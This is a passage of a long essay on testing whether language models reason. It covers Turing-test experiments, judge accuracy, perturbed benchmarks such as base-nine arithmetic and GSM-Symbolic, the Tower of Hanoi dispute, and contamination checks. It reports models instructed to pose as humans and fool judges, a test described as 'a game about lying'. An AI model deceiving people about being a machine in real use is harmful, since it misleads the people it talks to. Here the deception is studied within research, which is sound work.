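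If a stimulus is anything that led up to a remark, both reports are tied to stimuli, and the word is as empty as Chomsky thought it was in Skinner's theory. If a stimulus is an event that determines what the speaker will say, the shopkeeper's request was not one, and the agent meets this part of the criterion about as well as the technician does. However, the technician can drop the job for a purpose of his own, such as starting a rival shop, while an agent that dropped it would, on Carchidi's account, be malfunctioning. Carchidi says he would change his mind if an agent's behaviour had no identifiable stimuli and others found it appropriate without treating the agent as an extension of themselves. But he doesn't explain how to tell such behaviour from a malfunction by watching it.

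The report about the backups is still useful evidence about whether the agent reasons, because the request didn't mention backups or supply the report's wording. Its usefulness depends on what the agent does on other jobs. If the agent's instructions tell it to check the backups of every website it works on, the report shows only that it followed them.

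## Imitation games run with human judges

The interrogator in Turing's game only has to say which of two witnesses is human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this game with language models as the machine witness. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from an online panel. Each participant played eight rounds, either as an interrogator or as a human witness. Interrogators used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine for five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen first circulated the results, which cover 1,023 games, in March 2025.

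The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and Weizenbaum's ELIZA. The language models were given a short prompt that told them little more than that they were taking part in a Turing test. GPT-4.5 and Llama also played some games with a persona prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, describes a later replication with 205 new participants, fifteen-minute games, and GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5. The table shows how often interrogators chose each machine as the human.

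| Machine | Instructions | Time | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Short prompt | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Short prompt | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its own script | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Short prompt | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
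| ELIZA | Its own script | 15 minutes | 17% |

Llama did exactly as well with three times as much time. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5, but the model, the participants and the time had all changed, so the figures do not show which of these mattered.

### Thirty per cent or fifty

A machine meets Turing's forecast if interrogators choose it as the human in at least 30% of games. GPT-4.5 and Llama did so even with the short prompt. Jones and Bergen set the threshold at 50%, which both models reached only with the persona. GPT-4o and ELIZA fell short of both thresholds.

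The 50% mark is a better test than the 30% mark of whether interrogators can tell the witnesses apart, because an interrogator who mistakes the machine for the human in 30% of games is still right in the other 70%.

The verdict also depends on the choice of pass mark in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025). Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one written by a language model on the same topic. Readers took the artificial discussion for the real one in 39% of comparisons. That exceeds the traditional 30%, as Bouleimen and colleagues point out, but readers still picked the real discussion 61% of the time, so they could see some difference. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the artificial discussion and 56% when a smaller Llama model had.

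Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, almost three times as often as they chose the real person. If they had seen no difference between the two, they would have chosen GPT-4.5 in about half of the games. They had therefore noticed a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than the human witnesses did.

### Checking that the judges can judge

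A pass at exactly 50% means the interrogators failed to find a difference. They might have failed because there was none, because they asked poor questions, or because they paid no attention. If they had clicked at random, every machine would have scored about 50% and passed.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise an obvious machine. If they couldn't, their failure to recognise a more convincing one would mean nothing. Interrogators identified ELIZA in 77% of the short games and 83% of the long ones, so they were not guessing. But ELIZA is very easy to identify, and they might still have missed a more convincing machine. GPT-4o provides a harder check, since it writes fluent English and remembers what the interrogator has said, and interrogators identified it just as often.

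The similar scores of ELIZA and GPT-4o also show that success in the game depends little on ability. GPT-4o can write a working program or explain a proof, while ELIZA can only rearrange the user's words, so GPT-4o should have scored far higher if the game measured reasoning.

### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, for example by asking what the witness had done that day, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) reports that interrogators in recent games of this kind used logic or mathematics in just 3% of conversations. At that rate, about 30 of the 1,023 games would have included such a question. If those games were spread evenly over the six combinations of machine and prompt, each combination would have had about five, which is far too few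 to judge how well GPT-4.5 reasons.

Interrogators relied on signs that had little to do with reasoning. Dolan reports that they tended to choose as the human a witness who made small typing errors, didn't know about some topic, or answered directly without sounding formal. Bergen told Dolan that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

The clearest evidence of this is the persona prompt, which raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% without changing the model's weights. Telling a model to be shy and use slang is very unlikely to make it reason better, so most of the extra 37 points must have come from the model's manner.

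A model can learn to sound like a shy young person from its training text, so it may not need the reasoning an actor uses to infer what such a person would say about a subject the script never mentions. Working out which part would fool the interrogator is harder, and Jones and Bergen did that for the models. Bergen suggested to Dolan that the models could appear human but were less good at figuring out what that would take.

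### A model that wrote its own part

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran an imitation game in Finnish. They described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. It proposed playing a Finn aged between 18 and 35 who writes short, casual messages. The character should sometimes hesitate, forget details, contradict itself a little and dodge questions, and should avoid understanding everything too quickly.

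Of 36 final verdicts on ChatGPT, 17 were right, 16 were wrong, and in three the judge was too uncertain for the researchers to count the verdict. The researchers had expected the model to fail because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English in training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In earlier games with human players, majority Finns had also been hard to imitate, even for Somali immigrants' children who had grown up in Finland.

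Judges did worst when they relied on language. In 23 assessments, sixteen judges said that colloquial Finnish was a sign of a human writer. They were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in the other six. One judge asked both witnesses what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness advised worrying less about what others think, and the other recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge picked the first as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, and did not mention the advice. Judges who asked about things that language models supposedly do badly were right more often than wrong, but there were only 24 such assessments, so this could be due to chance.

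ChatGPT's choice of role shows that a model no longer needs a researcher to tell it how to seem human. The choice might involve a little reasoning about the judges, or it might equally be a learned pattern, since people have written a great deal about what gives chatbots away.

The Finnish result is also limited evidence of perfect imitation. Segersven and Henttonen score each game from −1 for a wrong verdict to 1 for a right one. The average was 0.03, but with only 36 games the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about twice as often as wrong. The experiment did not include a weak program such as ELIZA, so it did not show whether these judges could catch a poor imitator. The researchers had also told the model to match the length of the human answer, which removed one clue.

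### Whether the difference is in the text

An interrogator may miss a difference that somebody else could find. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, investigated this with Strange Stories, a psychological test that asks why a character in a short story lied, joked or misunderstood. They collected answers from people and from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, without asking the models to imitate people, and kept only the answers that earned full marks. Each of 3,824 human judges then read one story with a human answer and a machine answer, and had to identify either the human's or the machine's.

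Zhao and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy on a scale where 0 means guessing. Judges looking for the machine's answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 but 0.77 against GPT-5. When looking for the human's answer, they scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical model that used twelve features of the text, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy.

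The judges had therefore missed a real difference. They still gave considerable weight to length, which had distinguished GPT-4's long answers but no longer distinguished GPT-5's. They made little use of GPT-5's denser punctuation and rarer typing errors. When GPT-5 was the judge, it used these features and scored about 2 on both tasks.

Every answer in this experiment was correct and the test's markers had scored them equally, yet the statistical model could identify the machine more than nine times in ten. A machine's use of commas, like its answer to French's question about breakfast cereals, can reveal that it is a machine without showing whether it can reason. The correct answers don't prove that GPT-5 reasoned either, because Strange Stories is a published test and GPT-5's training text may have included discussions of it.

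### Language models as judges

The same method can be applied to transcripts of real games. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less accurate at telling humans from machines than interrogators who had held the conversations. People who only read the transcripts were also less accurate than the interrogators, which is one reason to let judges ask their own questions.

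By 2026 the best language models were better than live interrogators at telling humans from machines. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave models 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human witness in 77.9% of pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 75.9%, while the original interrogators were right in 54.6%. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that the models had an advantage, because they came out later than the machines they were judging and may have been trained on text from those machines.

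The persona fooled these judges too. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.8% against machines without it to 59.0% against machines with it, and GPT-5.5's fell from 93.4% to 57.6%. But GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how predictable each word would be to a language model, was about equally accurate in both cases, at 89.4% overall. The persona changed what readers notice but not the statistical patterns GPTZero detects. GPTZero did badly only against ELIZA, which it identified as a machine just 59% of the time because ELIZA's sentences lack those patterns. Claude and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA as a machine every time.

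These judges always had to choose between one human and one machine. A judge that sees one witness at a time can call everyone human. In *When machines judge humanness*, a study from Université Paris Cité, seven language models from around the spring of 2025 each put up to ten questions to a hidden witness. According to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten*, the models recognised 123 of 140 humans but only 3 of 98 machines. That makes 126 correct verdicts out of 238, or 53%. A judge that said "human" every time would have been right in 140 tests, or 59%.

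The judges caught three machines, all of which had received only a brief instruction to act human. Inc. Russia reports that overly tidy, structured answers gave them away. In another 49 tests, the machine played a 21-year-old runner who liked playing jazz trumpet and made occasional typing errors, and no judge caught it. Claude asked mostly about thinking and reasoning, while ChatGPT asked about feelings and memories, but neither approach worked. A question about reasoning helps only if the judge knows what a poor answer would look like.

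Machine judges in a group setting also tended to label players human too readily. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 artificial players, built on small, freely available language models, into chat rooms of four. After three minutes, everyone had to say who in the room was human. People were 72% accurate and the machines 47%, largely because of this tendency.

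Di Maio and colleagues describe their scoring in two inconsistent ways, which makes the 72% hard to interpret. If it counts verdicts on individual players, someone who named nobody as human would also have scored 72%. This is because only half of the players whom people named as human were human, so the wrong choices cancelled out the right ones. The machines were easy to spot in some respects, since their messages were more than three times as long as people's and had about half as many spelling mistakes.

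Mitropolsky and colleagues ran the game without people, with one language model imitating another and a copy of the imitated model as the judge. For example, Google's Gemini pretends to be Claude, and Claude has to decide whether it is talking to Gemini or to another Claude. In 62.6% of the games they analysed, the judge asked at least one question about science, logic, coding or general knowledge, or asked for an explanation. This category is much broader than the logic and mathematics that human interrogators used in 3% of conversations, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the model judges clearly tested knowledge and reasoning more often.

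Nine models ranked in roughly the same order on these scores as on standard tests of ability. This makes sense if the judge asks hard questions, because a weak model cannot imitate a strong one's correct answers. But judges asked about style or identity in 88.5% of games. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore repeated the games among the three strongest models with instructions that ruled out such clues, and in one version told judges to ask difficult questions. Most results held, although some changed when Claude was the judge.

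Claude recognised Gemini's imitation 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% after three or more. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, was almost always fooled, however many questions it asked.

### A stricter game

Lengthening the game can make it stricter, but the number of questions is a better measure of length than the number of minutes. Jones and Bergen tried fifteen-minute games. The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges typically asked only five questions while also answering somebody else's. Ministral's results suggest that more questions don't help a judge who cannot ask good ones.

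None of these researchers trained their interrogators. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and how much people said they knew about language models. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, perhaps because they had learned what its answers are usually like. Teaching interrogators those patterns would help them detect machines, but a test of reasoning needs interrogators who can recognise understanding. They could practise by questioning students, some of whom understand a subject and some of whom have only memorised the textbook. Interrogators who could not tell the two groups apart would not be qualified to judge a machine. This would be a more relevant check than ELIZA because it shows whether an interrogator can detect imitation of reasoning.

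The questions would also have to test reasoning. So far only machine judges have been instructed to ask hard questions, and they were trying to identify a model. A human examiner could describe the rules of an invented card game, ask each witness for the best move, then change one rule and ask whether the move is still good and why. Small talk would be pointless because the examiner would be marking answers, not guessing who was human.

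That change would also remove the usual need for deception. UC San Diego Today's *AI can seem more human than real humans* quotes Jones as saying that for the models the test is "a game about lying". Zhao and colleagues avoided the lying, but their judges read only finished answers and could not ask follow-up questions. In a stricter game, run like an oral examination, the machine could give its best answer at once without having to hide what it is. Human witnesses would still take part, to show how well people do on the same questions. To keep style from influencing the marks, someone could correct the spelling and even out the length of all the answers, and a second examiner who had not seen the conversation could then mark them.

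Researchers have tried longer games, hard questions and honest witnesses separately, but none of these experiments combined them or used trained examiners. In a game with all four features, judges would no longer be surprised to learn that a charming stranger was a machine. The game would also depend much more on the questions, which would have to be new to the witnesses.

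## Familiar problems with one thing changed

A tester can make a new question by changing one thing in a problem the witness already solves. A witness who worked out the first answer should be able to work out the second by the same method. Psychologists tried this on monkeys and apes long before anyone tried it on language models, and their experiments show that a tester can easily misread the result.

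### The trap tube

Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994), in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, tested four monkeys that already knew how to push a reward out of a tube with a stick. The new tube had a hole in the middle with a small trap below it. If a monkey put the stick in at the wrong end, it pushed the reward into the trap. Three monkeys did no better than chance in 140 trials each. The fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of its last 60 trials.

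Rb may have foreseen that the reward would fall into the hole. But it could have done just as well by always putting the stick in at the end farther from the reward, which always works when the trap is in the middle. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters turned the tube over so that the trap sat harmlessly on top, and Rb still avoided it.

Adult humans do much the same, although this looks like a routine continuing after it has lost its purpose. In an experiment published in 2005, ten university students pushed sweets out of similar tubes and avoided every working trap. When the traps were upside down and the sweet lay nearer one end, they still put the stick in at the far end in 36 of 40 trials. A chimpanzee called Megan had done so in 39 of 40, which researchers had taken as evidence that she did not understand how the trap worked. The students plainly did understand it. They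 seem to have preferred to push the sweet the shorter way, since they chose each end equally often when it lay in the middle.

The same psychologists showed 19 other students a drawing of two rakes, either of which would pull in a reward. One rake had a hole on its side of the table, placed where the reward could not fall into it. Fifteen students chose the other rake, usually explaining that it made losing the reward less likely. A subject may therefore avoid a harmless hole because it understands what holes do.

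In a better test, following the old habit leads to failure. When the experimenters moved the trap away from the middle of the tube, Rb's rule sent the reward into the trap from some positions. Rb succeeded in only 20% of these trials, where choosing ends at random would have given 50%. This is much stronger evidence against Rb than the result with the upside-down trap. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, gave a similar test to two chimpanzees that had mastered the original tube. One made a single mistake, on its first attempt, and the other made three in 30 trials. Either they had not been relying on distance alone, or they replaced that rule very quickly.

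An animal may also fail because the task is awkward for it. Pushing a reward away is difficult for primates, so Mulcahy and Call let ten apes rake it towards them instead. Three of the apes then avoided the trap only when it worked, although they failed the original task. *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool Use* (2009) also reports that including a tool greatly affected whether chimpanzees could solve the problem. Horner and Whiten (2007) found that even children of three and four had trouble with the tube, while children of five and six mastered it.

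### The same digits in base nine

A tester applies this design to a language model by picking a kind of problem that the model solves well. Keeping the reasoning the same, the tester changes either surface details, such as names and numbers, or one of the rules, and measures how far accuracy falls.

The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, where a column carries as soon as it reaches nine. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1, also makes nine, so one does the same again. Anyone who understands carrying can use this procedure in both bases. A model that answers 89 when asked to add in base nine has given the base-ten answer, which is impossible there because base nine has no digit 9.

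A drop in a model's accuracy means little until the tester knows how much people's accuracy drops on the same problems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 96% of the ordinary problems right and 66% of the changed ones, a drop of 30 points. If people go from 94% to 90%, the model has lost 26 points more than people, and its method needs explaining. If people go from 94% to 62%, a drop of 32 points, the changed problems are harder for everyone, and the model's drop is no evidence that it reasons worse than people do.

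In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 kinds of task and tested four models of the time. The table gives some results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, when it was told to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Ordinary version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a program does | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
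| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100% | 61% |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

The chess score is close to the 50% that guessing would give. A model might do this badly because it misinterpreted the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easy question to check. For base nine, they asked for the number after a given one, and GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops now stood, and it was always right. GPT-4 usually interpreted the changed rule correctly but could not apply it reliably.

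Other results help explain why GPT-4's accuracy at addition fell. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten. Familiarity therefore mattered more than closeness to the ordinary rule. But when Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, accuracy in base nine rose to 88.4%. Sixteen examples are far too few to teach addition from scratch, so GPT-4 must already have had much of the procedure. These results fit well with Wu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and reciting can occur together in one system.

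"Reasoning or Reciting?" did not test any people, but it conjectures that they might do worse under a time limit and would adapt if they had long enough to think and check their work. That is plausible for the arithmetic task, at least for adults who have learned about number bases and have a pencil. It is less obvious for the guitar task, in which GPT-4 had to find chord fingerings for retuned strings. The figures are also out of date, since they describe a version of GPT-4 from March 2023.

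### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) mostly changed the surface details of problems and kept the rules for solving them. They started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic word problems. They turned 100 of these into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems. In harder versions they added one or two clauses that affected the answer. In the most famous version they added a statement that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

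In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and a small Llama model both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
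| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these drops as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. Some columns support this better than others. GPT-4o's score barely fell when the names and numbers changed. Other models' scores fell further, but each original score is based on only 100 problems, so chance alone can shift it by several points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that these drops are not significant on a statistical test proposed by their critics. Extra clauses make a problem harder for any solver, so interpreting the fourth column requires human scores for comparison.

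The irrelevant statements are better evidence, because the falls in accuracy are far too large to be luck and the arithmetic is no harder. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the added statement mostly did not help, although some weaker models improved a good deal. Some of the problems are unclear, however. In one, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A pupil might well do the same, reasonably assuming that nobody would mention the donations without a purpose. A wrong answer to the kiwi problem is much harder to excuse, because a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count.

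Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the performance of a schoolchild with real understanding would not vary so much from one version of a problem to another, but they did not test any schoolchildren. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), an earlier study of the same weakness, cites research in which irrelevant information also disturbed inattentive children and poor problem solvers. A short classroom experiment could measure how far pupils' scores would fall on the kiwi problems.

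Removing the distraction from a problem can show whether a distracted model could have solved it. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) tested this by having a Llama 2 model first extract the relevant parts of each problem and then solve what was left. Accuracy rose by about 12% when the irrelevant sentence was on another subject and about 10% when it was on the same subject. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy. The model could do the arithmetic in the additional problems it solved, but the irrelevant sentence had kept it from doing so.

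Later models are harder to distract, but distractors still lower their scores. *DAGGER* (2026) reports tests on Bengali word problems with added distractors. Models trained to reason at length before answering still lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, and they wrote about 3,100 tokens per problem, compared with about 600 for standard models. The best of them, Qwen 3-8B, solved 71.4%. The most damaging distractors gave quantities belonging to somebody else in the story. Qwen 3-8B is a small model, however, so its score is weak evidence of how well the leading systems of 2026 would do.

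Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, had to write their own irrelevant statements because Mirzadeh and colleagues never released theirs. As a control, they also tested neutral sentences of the same length containing the same numbers. These lowered accuracy less than the misleading ones did, so extra length and numbers cannot explain the whole fall. In Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024, they traced the failures to the point where the model selects which operations to perform. Strengthening certain parts of the network, without retraining it, corrected about half of the problems the model had got wrong. This would not have worked on a system that had only memorised answers, because it would have had no correct plan to recover.

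### The Illusion of Thinking

Besides the names and numbers in a problem, a tester can change its size. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which they kept the rules of four puzzles the same and made the puzzles bigger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg when needed and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

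To move n discs, one moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Five discs take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. The method is the same for every size, so a solver who understands it for five discs should understand it for ten. In the other puzzles, the models had to swap two colours of draughts pieces along a row, restack blocks, and ferry pairs of people across a river while following a rule about who could be left with whom. A simulator checked every move.

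Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write out long reasoning before they answer, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on, with similar models that don't. On small puzzles the reasoning models had no advantage and sometimes did worse. On medium ones they were clearly better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed completely. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but close to the size at which they failed they began to write less, even though they had room left. Including the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reasoning that generalises.

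Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with help from Anthropic's model Claude Opus. He objected that the models had to list every move within an output limit, and that they sometimes wrote that they were stopping because the list was too long. If each move takes ten tokens, fifteen discs need about 328,000 tokens, roughly five times Claude's limit of 64,000, so failures on puzzles of that size are uninformative. But the models were already failing at ten discs, which need only about 10,000 tokens, so the limit alone does not explain the collapse.

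Small slips could explain more of it. The simulator accepted a solution only if every move was right. A solver that knows the method but gets one move in a hundred wrong will solve the five-disc puzzle with probability 0.99³¹ ≈ 0.73, and the ten-disc puzzle with probability 0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.00003. Its score would collapse between those sizes even though it understood the method equally well at both. Most people writing out 1,023 moves would make a slip too, and the Apple researchers had no human group for comparison. Slips do not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, though giving up on a tedious list might.

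Lawsen's second objection was that some of the river puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, nobody can get everyone across under the rules, yet the models lost marks for failing. He was right, and this was a serious mistake in the study. But the models also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce the 31 moves for the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost without error, so the length of the solution doesn't explain why it failed the river puzzle. The Apple researchers suggested that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare in training text, while the Tower of Hanoi is common.

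Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs, and they wrote it successfully. He took this as a sign that they knew the method. The evidence is weak, because the program is a stock exercise in programming courses. A model could easily have stored it, and might write it down without being able to follow it.

Later reruns tested the objections separately. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) let models work through the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that the output limit no longer mattered, and they still had trouble at around eight discs. When the researchers used only solvable versions of the river puzzle, models solved some with more than a hundred pairs. Those large puzzles may be easier than they sound, since a boat for four can ferry any number of pairs by repeating one pattern.

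In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues took the stepwise approach further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their software gave a language model the method and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The system completed the 1,048,575 moves for twenty discs without a mistake. The individual moves are therefore well within a model's ability, and the hard part is keeping its place over a long run. But the software kept track of the position and the researchers supplied the method, so the result is not evidence that the model could have worked out the plan itself.

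The original paper showed less than its title implied. The models' failure to use a method they had been given is still hard to reconcile with the view that they reason as carefully as a patient person would. The sudden fall to zero is much weaker evidence, because the scoring would produce such a fall for any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

### How testers detect contamination

A good score on a well-known problem, such as the Tower of Hanoi, may come from the training text. The most direct check is to search that text for long runs of words that also appear in the test. Usually only the developers can do this, and the search will miss reworded or translated questions.

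Outsiders can test whether a model has seen a question before by giving it the first half and checking whether it writes the second half word for word. A story about a girl with some apples could continue in thousands of ways, so an exact match is very unlikely unless the model has seen the question. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used this method on a Qwen2.5 mathematics model. The model exactly completed more than half of the questions in one popular set, but none in a set released after the model.

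A subtler check uses the order of the questions. It works for models that output the probability they assign to a given text. The tester computes the probability of the whole test in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the model was not trained on the test, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. If the published order is the most probable, the model was probably trained on the test file.

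Testers can also write a new set of similar questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe how other researchers did this for GSM8K with a set called GSM1K, which they kept private so that models would not be trained on it. If the new questions are equally hard, a model that does much better on the old set has probably seen some of it. Mirzadeh and colleagues applied similar reasoning to their own templates and found that, for 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the scores on the 50 altered sets. They mention contamination as one possible explanation, but with so few original problems the pattern is only weak evidence.

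Avoiding contamination is easier than detecting it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses problems from a generator called iGSM, which its makers estimate can produce more than 90 trillion different solution patterns, not counting variations in names and numbers. A model is very unlikely to have seen any particular pattern in training, so fresh problems rule out stored answers. But the model may have trained on thousands of other problems from the same generator, and it could then rely on surface patterns learned from them.

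### What a fall can mean

A model that does worse on a changed problem may have memorised the original answer, or it may have a method that works only under familiar conditions. It may also have interpreted an unclear question differently from the person who wrote it, reached its length limit, or lost track of its steps in a long answer. Each explanation predicts a different result when the tester makes a further change.

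| Possible cause | Further change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | Compare two new versions, neither ever published | The model does equally badly on both, and well only on the original |
| Fragile method | Remove the misleading detail, or add worked examples | Accuracy recovers, and the earlier errors follow a pattern |
| Unclear question | Give it to people, then reword it | People make the same mistakes, and rewording helps both |
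| Limited working space | Let the model keep notes or answer in stages | Accuracy recovers, and the earlier errors increased with length |

The causes can also act together, and a tester can then estimate how much each contributes. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 problems like Oliver's wrong. When the tester rewords them to add that Oliver kept the small kiwis, the errors drop to 35. When the tester removes the sentence about size altogether, the errors drop to 5. Unclear wording then accounts for about 25 of the errors, distraction by a plainly irrelevant number for about 30, and neither for the last 5. If people make 30, 8 and 3 errors on the same three versions, the wording confuses them too, but the plainly irrelevant number accounts for only 5 of their errors, compared with 30 of the model's.

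An unclear question is the tester's fault, and a shortage of working space can often be fixed without changing the model. A memorised answer is plainly mechanical imitation. A fragile method is harder to classify, because it works on some new cases but not on all the ones a reasoner should manage. Many people who learned long division at school now have a fragile method for it, and GPT-4 had one for sums in base nine. It got more than a third of them right, whereas a list of base-ten answers would have got very few.

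## Unfamiliar environments and unsolved problems

Changing one detail of a familiar problem leaves most of it familiar. Descartes's action test required a machine to act sensibly in every situation of life, including those nobody had prepared it for. Two kinds of modern test come closest to this. In one, a system has to discover the rules of a small artificial world. In the other, it tries to solve a mathematical problem that nobody has solved, so it has no answer to copy.

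### Grid puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple made-up example, the rule is to copy the first grid and colour the inside of every closed loop red. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning per puzzle, and people take about five minutes.

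Chollet gave each puzzle its own rule so that memorising old puzzles would not help. The program that won a 2020 competition tried out combinations of ready-made operations and solved only about 20% of the puzzles (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Language models also did badly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

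The foundation, which runs the tests, doubts that such scores still show what they would have shown in 2019. Because the puzzles share a format, a developer can have a model invent millions of similar ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning. A new puzzle will then probably resemble one from training. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think showed a sign of something like this. It received the grids as numbers, and in its written reasoning it correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not named the test or said which number stood for which colour. The model had very probably met ARC puzzles in training. Descartes thought no builder could supply enough special arrangements, but training on millions of generated puzzles can supply a great many for one kind of task.

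### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Suppose that on the first level a key slides a block until it hits a wall, and the level ends when the block covers a grey square. On the third level, a second block moves the opposite way whenever the first one moves. A player that has learned only which keys won the first level is now stuck, while one that has worked out what the keys do can still predict how the first block will move.

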